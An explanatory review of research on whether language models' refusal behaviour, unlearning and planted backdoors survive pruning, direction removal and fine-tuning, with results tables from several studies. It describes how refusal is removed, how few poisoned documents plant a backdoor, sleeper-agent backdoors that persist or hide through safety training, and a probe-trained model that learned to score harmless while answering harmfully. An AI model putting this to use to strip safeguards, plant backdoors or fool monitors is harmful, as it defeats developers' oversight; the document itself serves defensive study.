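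Spreading refusal over more of the network might not protect it against both lesions and fine-tuning, because the two kinds of fragility may have different causes. A 2024 experiment by Boyi Wei and colleagues gave an early reason to suspect this. They isolated the weights that mattered for refusal but not for a model's other abilities, about 3% of the total. Removing these weights broke refusal, but freezing them did not protect it, because fine-tuning the other weights could still break it with little compute.

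Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two weights, *a* and *b*, is above 0.5, and that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Zeroing *a* stops the refusals and zeroing *b* changes nothing, so a lesion study identifies *a* as the critical weight. Even if a developer freezes *a*, fine-tuning can still lower *b* to −0.6, which brings the sum down to 0.4 and stops the refusals. A lesion study can therefore miss weights that don't affect refusal now but could override it if changed. Hase and colleagues suspected that editing such weights could also override a stored fact.

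### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested more directly whether tolerating lesions predicts surviving fine-tuning. In four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they shifted each layer's weights in a random direction by *α* times the length of that layer's weight vector. They then gave each altered model 80 harmful requests.

The altered models refused about as reliably as the original up to a certain distance, beyond which refusal collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin, and found it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues later found basins for every ability they tested, although Peng and colleagues had thought the shape was unique to safety because scores on three sets of exam questions changed more gradually.

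Refusal can fail before the rest of the model does. At *α* = −0.25 in one direction, LLaMA2 still solved a simple arithmetic problem but complied with a harmful request it had originally refused. At ±0.5 it produced gibberish.

Peng and colleagues introduced the VISAGE score to compare models. It is the average safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate) over values of *α* from −0.5 to 0.5 and over three random directions. LLaMA3-8B had the highest score, followed by LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

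They fine-tuned only two of the four on harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates on 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but by at most 4 percentage points, and ten examples were enough to remove most of the safety of both. With only two models, chance alone would identify the safer one half the time. The score is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists Vicuna at 77.4 instead of 73.3, a larger difference than the one between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

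The score is also a poor measure of how much change a model tolerates. As written, Peng and colleagues' formula leaves out points where every harmful request succeeds, so it measures the basin's average depth but not its width. Suppose model A answers no harmful requests up to *α* = 0.1 and all of them beyond that, while model B answers 10% of them up to *α* = 0.4 and all of them beyond that. A scores 100 and B scores 90, although B tolerates changes four times as large. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately.

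The score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. An earlier version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without it.

Keyword scoring is also a problem because it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even gibberish. It made the opposite error when an untuned LLaMA2 repeated its safety instructions, counting this as a refusal. The basin doesn't seem to be an artifact of keyword scoring, since scoring with LLaMAGuard 2, a separate safety classifier, produced a similar shape.

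The most serious limitation is that the changes were random. Peng and colleagues note that fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to a random one. When they fine-tuned LLaMA2 on 100 harmful examples, each of five passes moved it further from its starting point, until it left the basin. When they added 100 examples of safe answers, it stayed in the basin and kept refusing. Whether a model leaves its basin therefore depends on both the width of the basin and the direction in which the training data push the model. A good noise score also doesn't show that a model tolerates the removal of its critical parts.

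### Giving refusal backups

Two groups have since trained models to refuse even when the parts that normally produce refusal are missing.

Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that defaults to safety when a part breaks. Their method repeats three steps. It finds a direction that controls refusal, switches off that direction and all those found in earlier rounds, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are unit vectors at right angles that span the directions found so far, the method replaces each activation *h* with

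*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

Switching off a single direction is the same as an ordinary lesion to that direction. The training data contain 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. On the harmless prompts, the method switches nothing off, and it trains most of the models to keep their answers close to the original model's.

After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once, and the attack success rate rose from zero to only 1%. In a comparison version, each round switched off only the latest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. Removing that version's ten directions raised the attack success rate to 97%. Both versions had the same architecture, so the difference in tolerance came from the training.

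Some of the ten directions are better backups than others. Coalson and Hong added each one separately to the activations on harmless requests to test whether it could cause refusal by itself. Five directions made the model refuse more than 20% of these requests, and three of those made it refuse more than 90%. The last five directions found were barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds had pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures.

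The 1% figure also overstates the model's tolerance. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new refusal direction and removed it, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B was 17%. This is far below the undefended model's 93%, but removing that one direction weakened the model's refusals more than removing all ten that it had trained without. Across four models and two ways of finding the direction, the attack success rate averaged 2.5%.

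The retrained models were also partly protected against the removal of neurons. In three of four undefended models, removing the neurons most specific to refusal raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. In the retrained models, attack success did not pass 85% until accuracy had fallen by about 19%. Attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama3-8B.

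In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) work with neurons instead of directions. They find the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, and freeze those neurons' weights. During further safety training, they silence these neurons in stages, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse using the remaining neurons. At the end, they switch all the neurons back on.

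They then found and removed the neurons most specific to refusal in each finished model. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a detailed harmful answer). For neuron removal, the average uses the most harmful answer to each request over five rounds.

| Model | Neurons removed, original | Neurons removed, retrained | Direction removed, original | Direction removed, retrained |
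|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

So training without certain neurons also protected the models against losing a direction. The retrained models' harmfulness scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39, even when Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tripled the number of rounds.

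They repeated the training on Gemma-2-2B with parts of the method changed to find out what produced the tolerance. The same safety training with no neurons silenced lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Silencing random neurons during training gave 0.50, hardly any better. Silencing all the critical neurons from the start gave 0.38, and silencing them gradually gave 0.23. Dropout also silences units at random, so the random-neuron result is a reason to doubt that dropout would protect refusal against a targeted lesion.

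A model that tolerates one lesion may not tolerate another, even when both remove neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breakers, an older defence that trains a model to derail its own harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B, the defended model scored 0.16 with one method of choosing which neurons to remove and 0.79 with another. Their own model scored 0.11 and 0.03 with the same two methods.

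Neither pair of researchers tested whether safety edits survive fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong tested their models with lesions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly leave harmful fine-tuning out of scope. The missing experiment would take little work, since it only requires fine-tuning the finished models on ordinary conversations and counting how often they still refuse harmful requests.

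### Opposite results from lesions and fine-tuning

One study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), reports both tests on the same model. Its method trains a model for safety using its activations instead of its answers. The researchers started with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its ability to refuse. As the model wrote answers, probes scored its activations for harmfulness, and training pushed the activations towards harmless scores. They kept refitting the probes because a model trained against fixed probes learned to score as harmless while still giving harmful answers.

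They then removed refusal directions from the best of these models, trained against 16 probes at once, and from the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. In a separate test, they fine-tuned both models on 400 conversations. The table shows harmfulness on the same 0-to-1 scale. The starting values differ slightly because the two tests used different versions of the grading model.

| Test | Ordinary model | Probe-trained model |
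|---|---|---|
| Before removing directions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| After removing directions | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless conversations | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| After fine-tuning with 20% harmful conversations | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The ordinary model failed the lesion test but stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless data, while the probe-trained model passed the test but lost its safety after the same fine-tuning. Three other versions of the probe-trained model lost their safety too. A result on a lesion test therefore doesn't guarantee the same result after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data included harmful conversations, neither model stayed safe, although the probe-trained one was somewhat less harmful.

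The probe-trained model probably tolerated the lesion because the lesion removed the directions that control refusal, and the model explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, it reinterpreted the request or produced useless text. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, a probe-trained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Its tolerance of the lesion is therefore not evidence of backups. A lesion aimed at whatever produces the reinterpretation might have done much more damage.

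The two models also had different training histories. The probe-trained model was a base that complied with harmful requests, plus a small set of weight changes that made it safe. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning overrides these changes, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the result is better evidence about small safety updates than about lesion tolerance, and a model with real backups for refusal, such as Coalson and Hong's, might withstand fine-tuning better.

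### A stronger edit without a second copy

An edit can become more durable without gaining any backups. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened the safety training of LLaMA-2-7B with a simple calculation on its weights. They subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it to get a matrix of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the model. They then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into simple components ordered by size.

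A few of the largest components turned out to carry most of the safety. With only the six largest from each matrix, the model was as safe as with all the changes, to within one percentage point of attack success. LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, adds these six components to the model again, multiplied by 1.25:

new weights = original weights + Δ*W* + 1.25 × (six largest components of Δ*W*).

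The six components are then 2.25 times their former size. The method involves no further training.

Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with and without LoX on five datasets. They also tried mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which works only if the developer controls the fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
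|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Training to obey any request | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX reduced the damage in every case, and the model still learned nearly as much. For example, accuracy after training on word problems was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it.

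Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter region of the weights, where small changes do less harm to safety. Watts and colleagues likewise found that flatter models forgot less after fine-tuning. The components' larger size may also help directly. Suppose a model refuses as long as its safety component is above 0.5, and fine-tuning subtracts 0.8. A component of size 1 would fall to 0.2 and the model would stop refusing, while a component of size 2.25 would fall to 1.45 and the model would still refuse.

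A lesion that removes the component leaves zero in both cases. The stronger edit in this example therefore survives fine-tuning much better but tolerates a targeted lesion no better. It should tolerate random damage better because, like Bullinaria's regular items, its output starts further from the threshold. Many weak copies of a signal tolerate a targeted lesion better but survive fine-tuning less well, because gradient descent can shrink them all together.

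The amount of original safety training mattered too. Perin and colleagues trained four versions of the model on different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned each on word problems. After fine-tuning, 33% of attacks succeeded against the version trained on 22,500 safety examples, compared with 15% for the version trained on 65,600 (11% in their later table). Models lost more safety when fine-tuning caused a larger drop in the share of the total weight change that lay along the main safety components. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on four versions.

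### Does unlearning last?

Some safety edits, called unlearning, try to make a model forget dangerous or private information rather than refuse to give it. Unlearning can also fail after changes unrelated to that information. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues used quantisation, a common way to save memory, to round the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

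Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.5 with or without unlearning, so the edit is lost and the knowledge remains.

Fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back as well. Also in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. This resembles the connectionist relearning experiments and suggests that the unlearning methods hid the facts more than they removed them.

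An unlearned model that withstands rounding may still relearn quickly, because fine-tuning, unlike rounding, can push the weights towards the old knowledge. But some training methods seem to protect against both. Yicheng Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearning with cruder training algorithms, such as those that use only the sign of each gradient, often made the result more resistant to rounding and fine-tuning. They think the noisier updates move the weights to a region that is harder to disturb. In the same year, Chongyu Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, the method Watts and colleagues used in pretraining, made unlearned models harder to retrain. Both results support the idea that flatness protects an edit against several kinds of small change.

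## Do backdoors resist pruning and fine-tuning for the same reasons?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on an image. Unlike safety edits, backdoors are something developers want later changes to a model to remove. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so they usually prune the network or fine-tune it on clean, trigger-free data. Pruning is a kind of lesion, so backdoors offer another way to test whether behaviours that tolerate lesions also tend to survive fine-tuning.

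The argument for pruning is that a network learns a backdoor from a narrow set of examples, so the backdoor should occupy a few units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Removing those units should remove the backdoor and little else.

The same argument implies that fine-tuning on clean data should fail to remove the backdoor. Suppose a rectified linear unit receives a summed input of −2 on clean data and +3 when the trigger is present. On clean data, its output and the slope of its activation function are both zero. Fine-tuning changes the unit's outgoing weights in proportion to its output and its incoming weights in proportion to that slope, so neither set of weights changes.

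If the backdoor shares its units with ordinary behaviour, the predictions reverse. Pruning those units would harm ordinary performance, while fine-tuning would change them. On this account, a backdoor that resists one remedy should be vulnerable to the other.

### Idle units and shared units

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested pruning and fine-tuning on networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They measured how active each unit in the last convolutional layer was on clean inputs, then removed units from that layer, starting with the least active. When accuracy had dropped by about 4%, attack success (the share of triggered inputs that produce the unwanted output) had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed, partly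 because the first units removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs.

Liu and colleagues then tested backdoors that shared units with ordinary behaviour. Pruning no longer worked. The face backdoor kept succeeding until clean accuracy fell below 23%, and reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

The table compares fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it.

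| Network | Units the backdoor uses | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | idle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | idle | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | idle | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Only the traffic-sign results fit the prediction that fine-tuning works better against backdoors in shared units. Fine-tuning removed both backdoors in the face network, and in the speech network it worked slightly better against the backdoor in idle units. This may be because fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which can alter an idle unit's inputs even if the unit's own weights stay fixed.

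### Pruning the sensitive neurons

Low activity is a crude way to find a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by at most 40%, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network did, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's chosen class, even though the images contained no trigger. Wu and Wang argue that the scaling can switch on a dormant backdoor neuron.

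Their defence gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and adjusts the masks to minimise

0.2 × (loss of the masked network) + 0.8 × (its loss under the most harmful scaling).

It then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. With 500 clean images, the method removed 233 of the 4,810 neurons in an image classifier. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.46%, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.4%.

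Some backdoors are even more localized. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer cut attack success to 0.43%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer left it at 4.42% and reduced accuracy far more. There is therefore good evidence that backdoors in image networks depend on a few units, although looking for idle units is a poor way to find them.

### Language models give a mixed answer

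In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors are more localised than general ability in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They removed attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights, choosing the weights by size (across the whole model or within each layer) or at random. They used each of these five strategies to remove 0, 10, 50 or 90% of its target. The table shows average results at 0, 50 and 90%, with general ability measured by the MMLU exam questions.

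| Backdoor | Removed | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | nothing | 21% | about 58% |
| Stops refusals | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusals | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusals | 50% of weights across the model | 2% | 30% |
| Makes answers negative | nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Makes answers negative | 50% of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 44% |
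| Makes answers negative | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for the backdoor that stops refusals, at least when they remove attention heads or MLP layers. It fails for the backdoor that makes answers negative, which they describe as at least as distributed across the network as the model's general ability.

The first conclusion looks weaker after allowing for guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. A fall from 58% to 44% removes 42% of the score above chance. Removing half of the heads cut the refusal backdoor's success by 52%, which is not much more. Removing half of the MLP layers cut it by 67%, the only clear gap between the loss of attack success and the loss on MMLU. Removing half of the individual weights cut attack success by 90% and the MMLU score above chance by 85%. A damaged model may also fail to write a usable harmful answer even if the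 backdoor is intact.

The rise to between 61% and 81% is also hard to interpret, because a model at chance on MMLU may produce text that the grading model classifies as negative with or without the trigger. Showing that the backdoor itself survived would require testing the same pruned models on untriggered prompts for comparison.

These results count against the claim that backdoors in general are much more localised than other abilities. They don't directly test the claim about idle units, because none of the five strategies selected parts for being inactive on clean text.

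### Pruning attention heads

Results can also depend on the kind of trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune from BERT. The model classified sentences as positive or negative, and the backdoor made it label negative ones as positive. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure and the other was a biblical or poetic style. The table shows how many negative sentences still received the wrong label.

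| Defence | Structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Prune heads with the smallest gradients | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| The same, with a penalty on weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Prune heads with the least variance, layer by layer | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Prune random heads and combine several models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
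| Choose heads by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Prune heads with the least uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |

Gradient-based pruning did best against the structure trigger, and reinforcement learning did best against the style trigger. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed between 91% and 93% throughout.

But the main pruning method fine-tunes the model again after removing heads, so its score reflects both pruning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning came within 2 percentage points of the best result for each trigger. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either backdoor depended on particular heads. Every defence left more than a quarter of the negative sentences mislabelled.

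### How long backdoors last under clean training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training hid the behaviour instead of removing it, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

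Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did so in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

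Clean pretraining seems to erase a backdoor slowly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents were spread over 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion tokens. In the smallest model, there was about one per 48 million tokens, yet the backdoor was about equally effective in both. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset some forgetting. But doubling the clean text for the two smaller models also made little difference to the backdoor.

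Souly and colleagues also measured forgetting directly in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success started near 100% and declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One version lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had the stronger backdoor after 3,000 steps, so measuring persistence only once can be misleading. They compared only three versions and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant.

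Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend as much on what it does as on where it is. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about recorded speech. An encoder processes the sound, a connector translates the result, and a language model writes the answer. They kept a poisoned encoder frozen and trained the other two parts on clean data. The success rate of a backdoor that replaced the transcript fell from 99.2% to zero, while the rate for one that made the model call any speaker angry fell from 93.7% to 63.5%.

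The clean training did not change the poisoned encoder, so the transcript backdoor failed because the retrained connector stopped passing on its signal. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because emotion is ambiguous. An angry label is often plausible, so clean data contradict it less firmly than they contradict a false transcript.

When they instead reused only a poisoned connector, success on the emotion task was 19%, and with only a poisoned language model it was 17%. Both are close to chance for six emotions.

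### Removed backdoors can return

A defence can stop a backdoor from working but leave most of what the network learned about it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in image classifiers after several defences had reduced attack success to low levels. They retrained each network for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger.

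Retraining restored attack success by about 82% on average after adversarial neuron pruning and by about 85% after a defence based on fine-tuning. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in networks that had never had one, so the treated networks must have kept something that made relearning easy. The neurons that Wu and Wang's pruning method removes may be necessary for the backdoor but only part of it, unless the retraining revived those same neurons. Language models recover supposedly unlearned facts in a similar way.

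Fine-tuning networks on triggered images with the correct labels did have a lasting effect. In one set of tests by Min and colleagues, attack success rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% after retraining. Defenders normally can't use this method because they don't know the trigger.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and treated networks:

mixed weights = (1 − *t*) × backdoored weights + *t* × treated weights.

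Here *t* marks a position between the backdoored original (*t* = 0) and the fully treated network (*t* = 1). With the ordinary defences, attack success was above 20% once *t* fell below 0.5. With training on correctly labelled triggers, it stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2. The ordinary defences had left the network with weights from which the backdoor was easy to reach.

Min and colleagues' defence pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored network. It works like sharpness-aware minimisation, except that the temporary move at each step is back towards the backdoored network. It uses estimated triggers instead of the real ones. After the same retraining, average attack success was between 1% and 7.5%, but the defence reduced clean accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

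### Do the same backdoors resist both?

Backdoors resist pruning and fine-tuning for partly different reasons. A backdoor resists pruning when defenders can't remove its units without harming ordinary behaviour. It resists fine-tuning when the gradients from clean data do little to alter it, even if small weight changes in other directions would destroy it.

Wu and Wang provide the widest comparison, because they applied each defence to the same six backdoors. The table shows the attack success rates after each defence. Before any defence, the rates ranged from 93% to 100%.

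| Backdoor | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, doubled learning rate | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Blended pattern | 47.2% | 10.2% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| Varying trigger, one target | 1.0% | 1.7% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| Varying trigger, several targets | 1.4% | 1.8% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 12.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
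| Wave pattern | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The backdoor with the blended pattern resisted both fine-tuning and fine-pruning best, which suggests a common cause. But the backdoors with varying triggers almost disappeared under fine-tuning and survived fine-pruning much better, even though fine-pruning includes a round of fine-tuning.

Adversarial neuron pruning gives a cleaner comparison because it involves no fine-tuning. Across the six backdoors, the rank correlation between success rates after this pruning and after fine-tuning is about 0.3 at the lower learning rate and −0.1 at the higher one. These correlations can't show whether resistance to pruning and resistance to fine-tuning are linked, because there are only six backdoors and none has a success rate above 4% after pruning.

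In Liu and colleagues' three networks, the original backdoors ranked in the same order under pruning and fine-tuning, with the face-recognition backdoor the easiest to remove and the traffic-sign backdoor the hardest. This agreement is also weak evidence that backdoors resist both defenses for the same reasons, because the traffic-sign attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer, while the other two attacks required a specific wrong answer.

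Chapagain and colleagues compared fine-tuning with pruning on the same backdoors in language models, but their main method combined the two. Researchers could run a cleaner test on the models that Hughes and colleagues released by pruning one copy of each model, fine-tuning another on clean text, and comparing attack success with and without the trigger.
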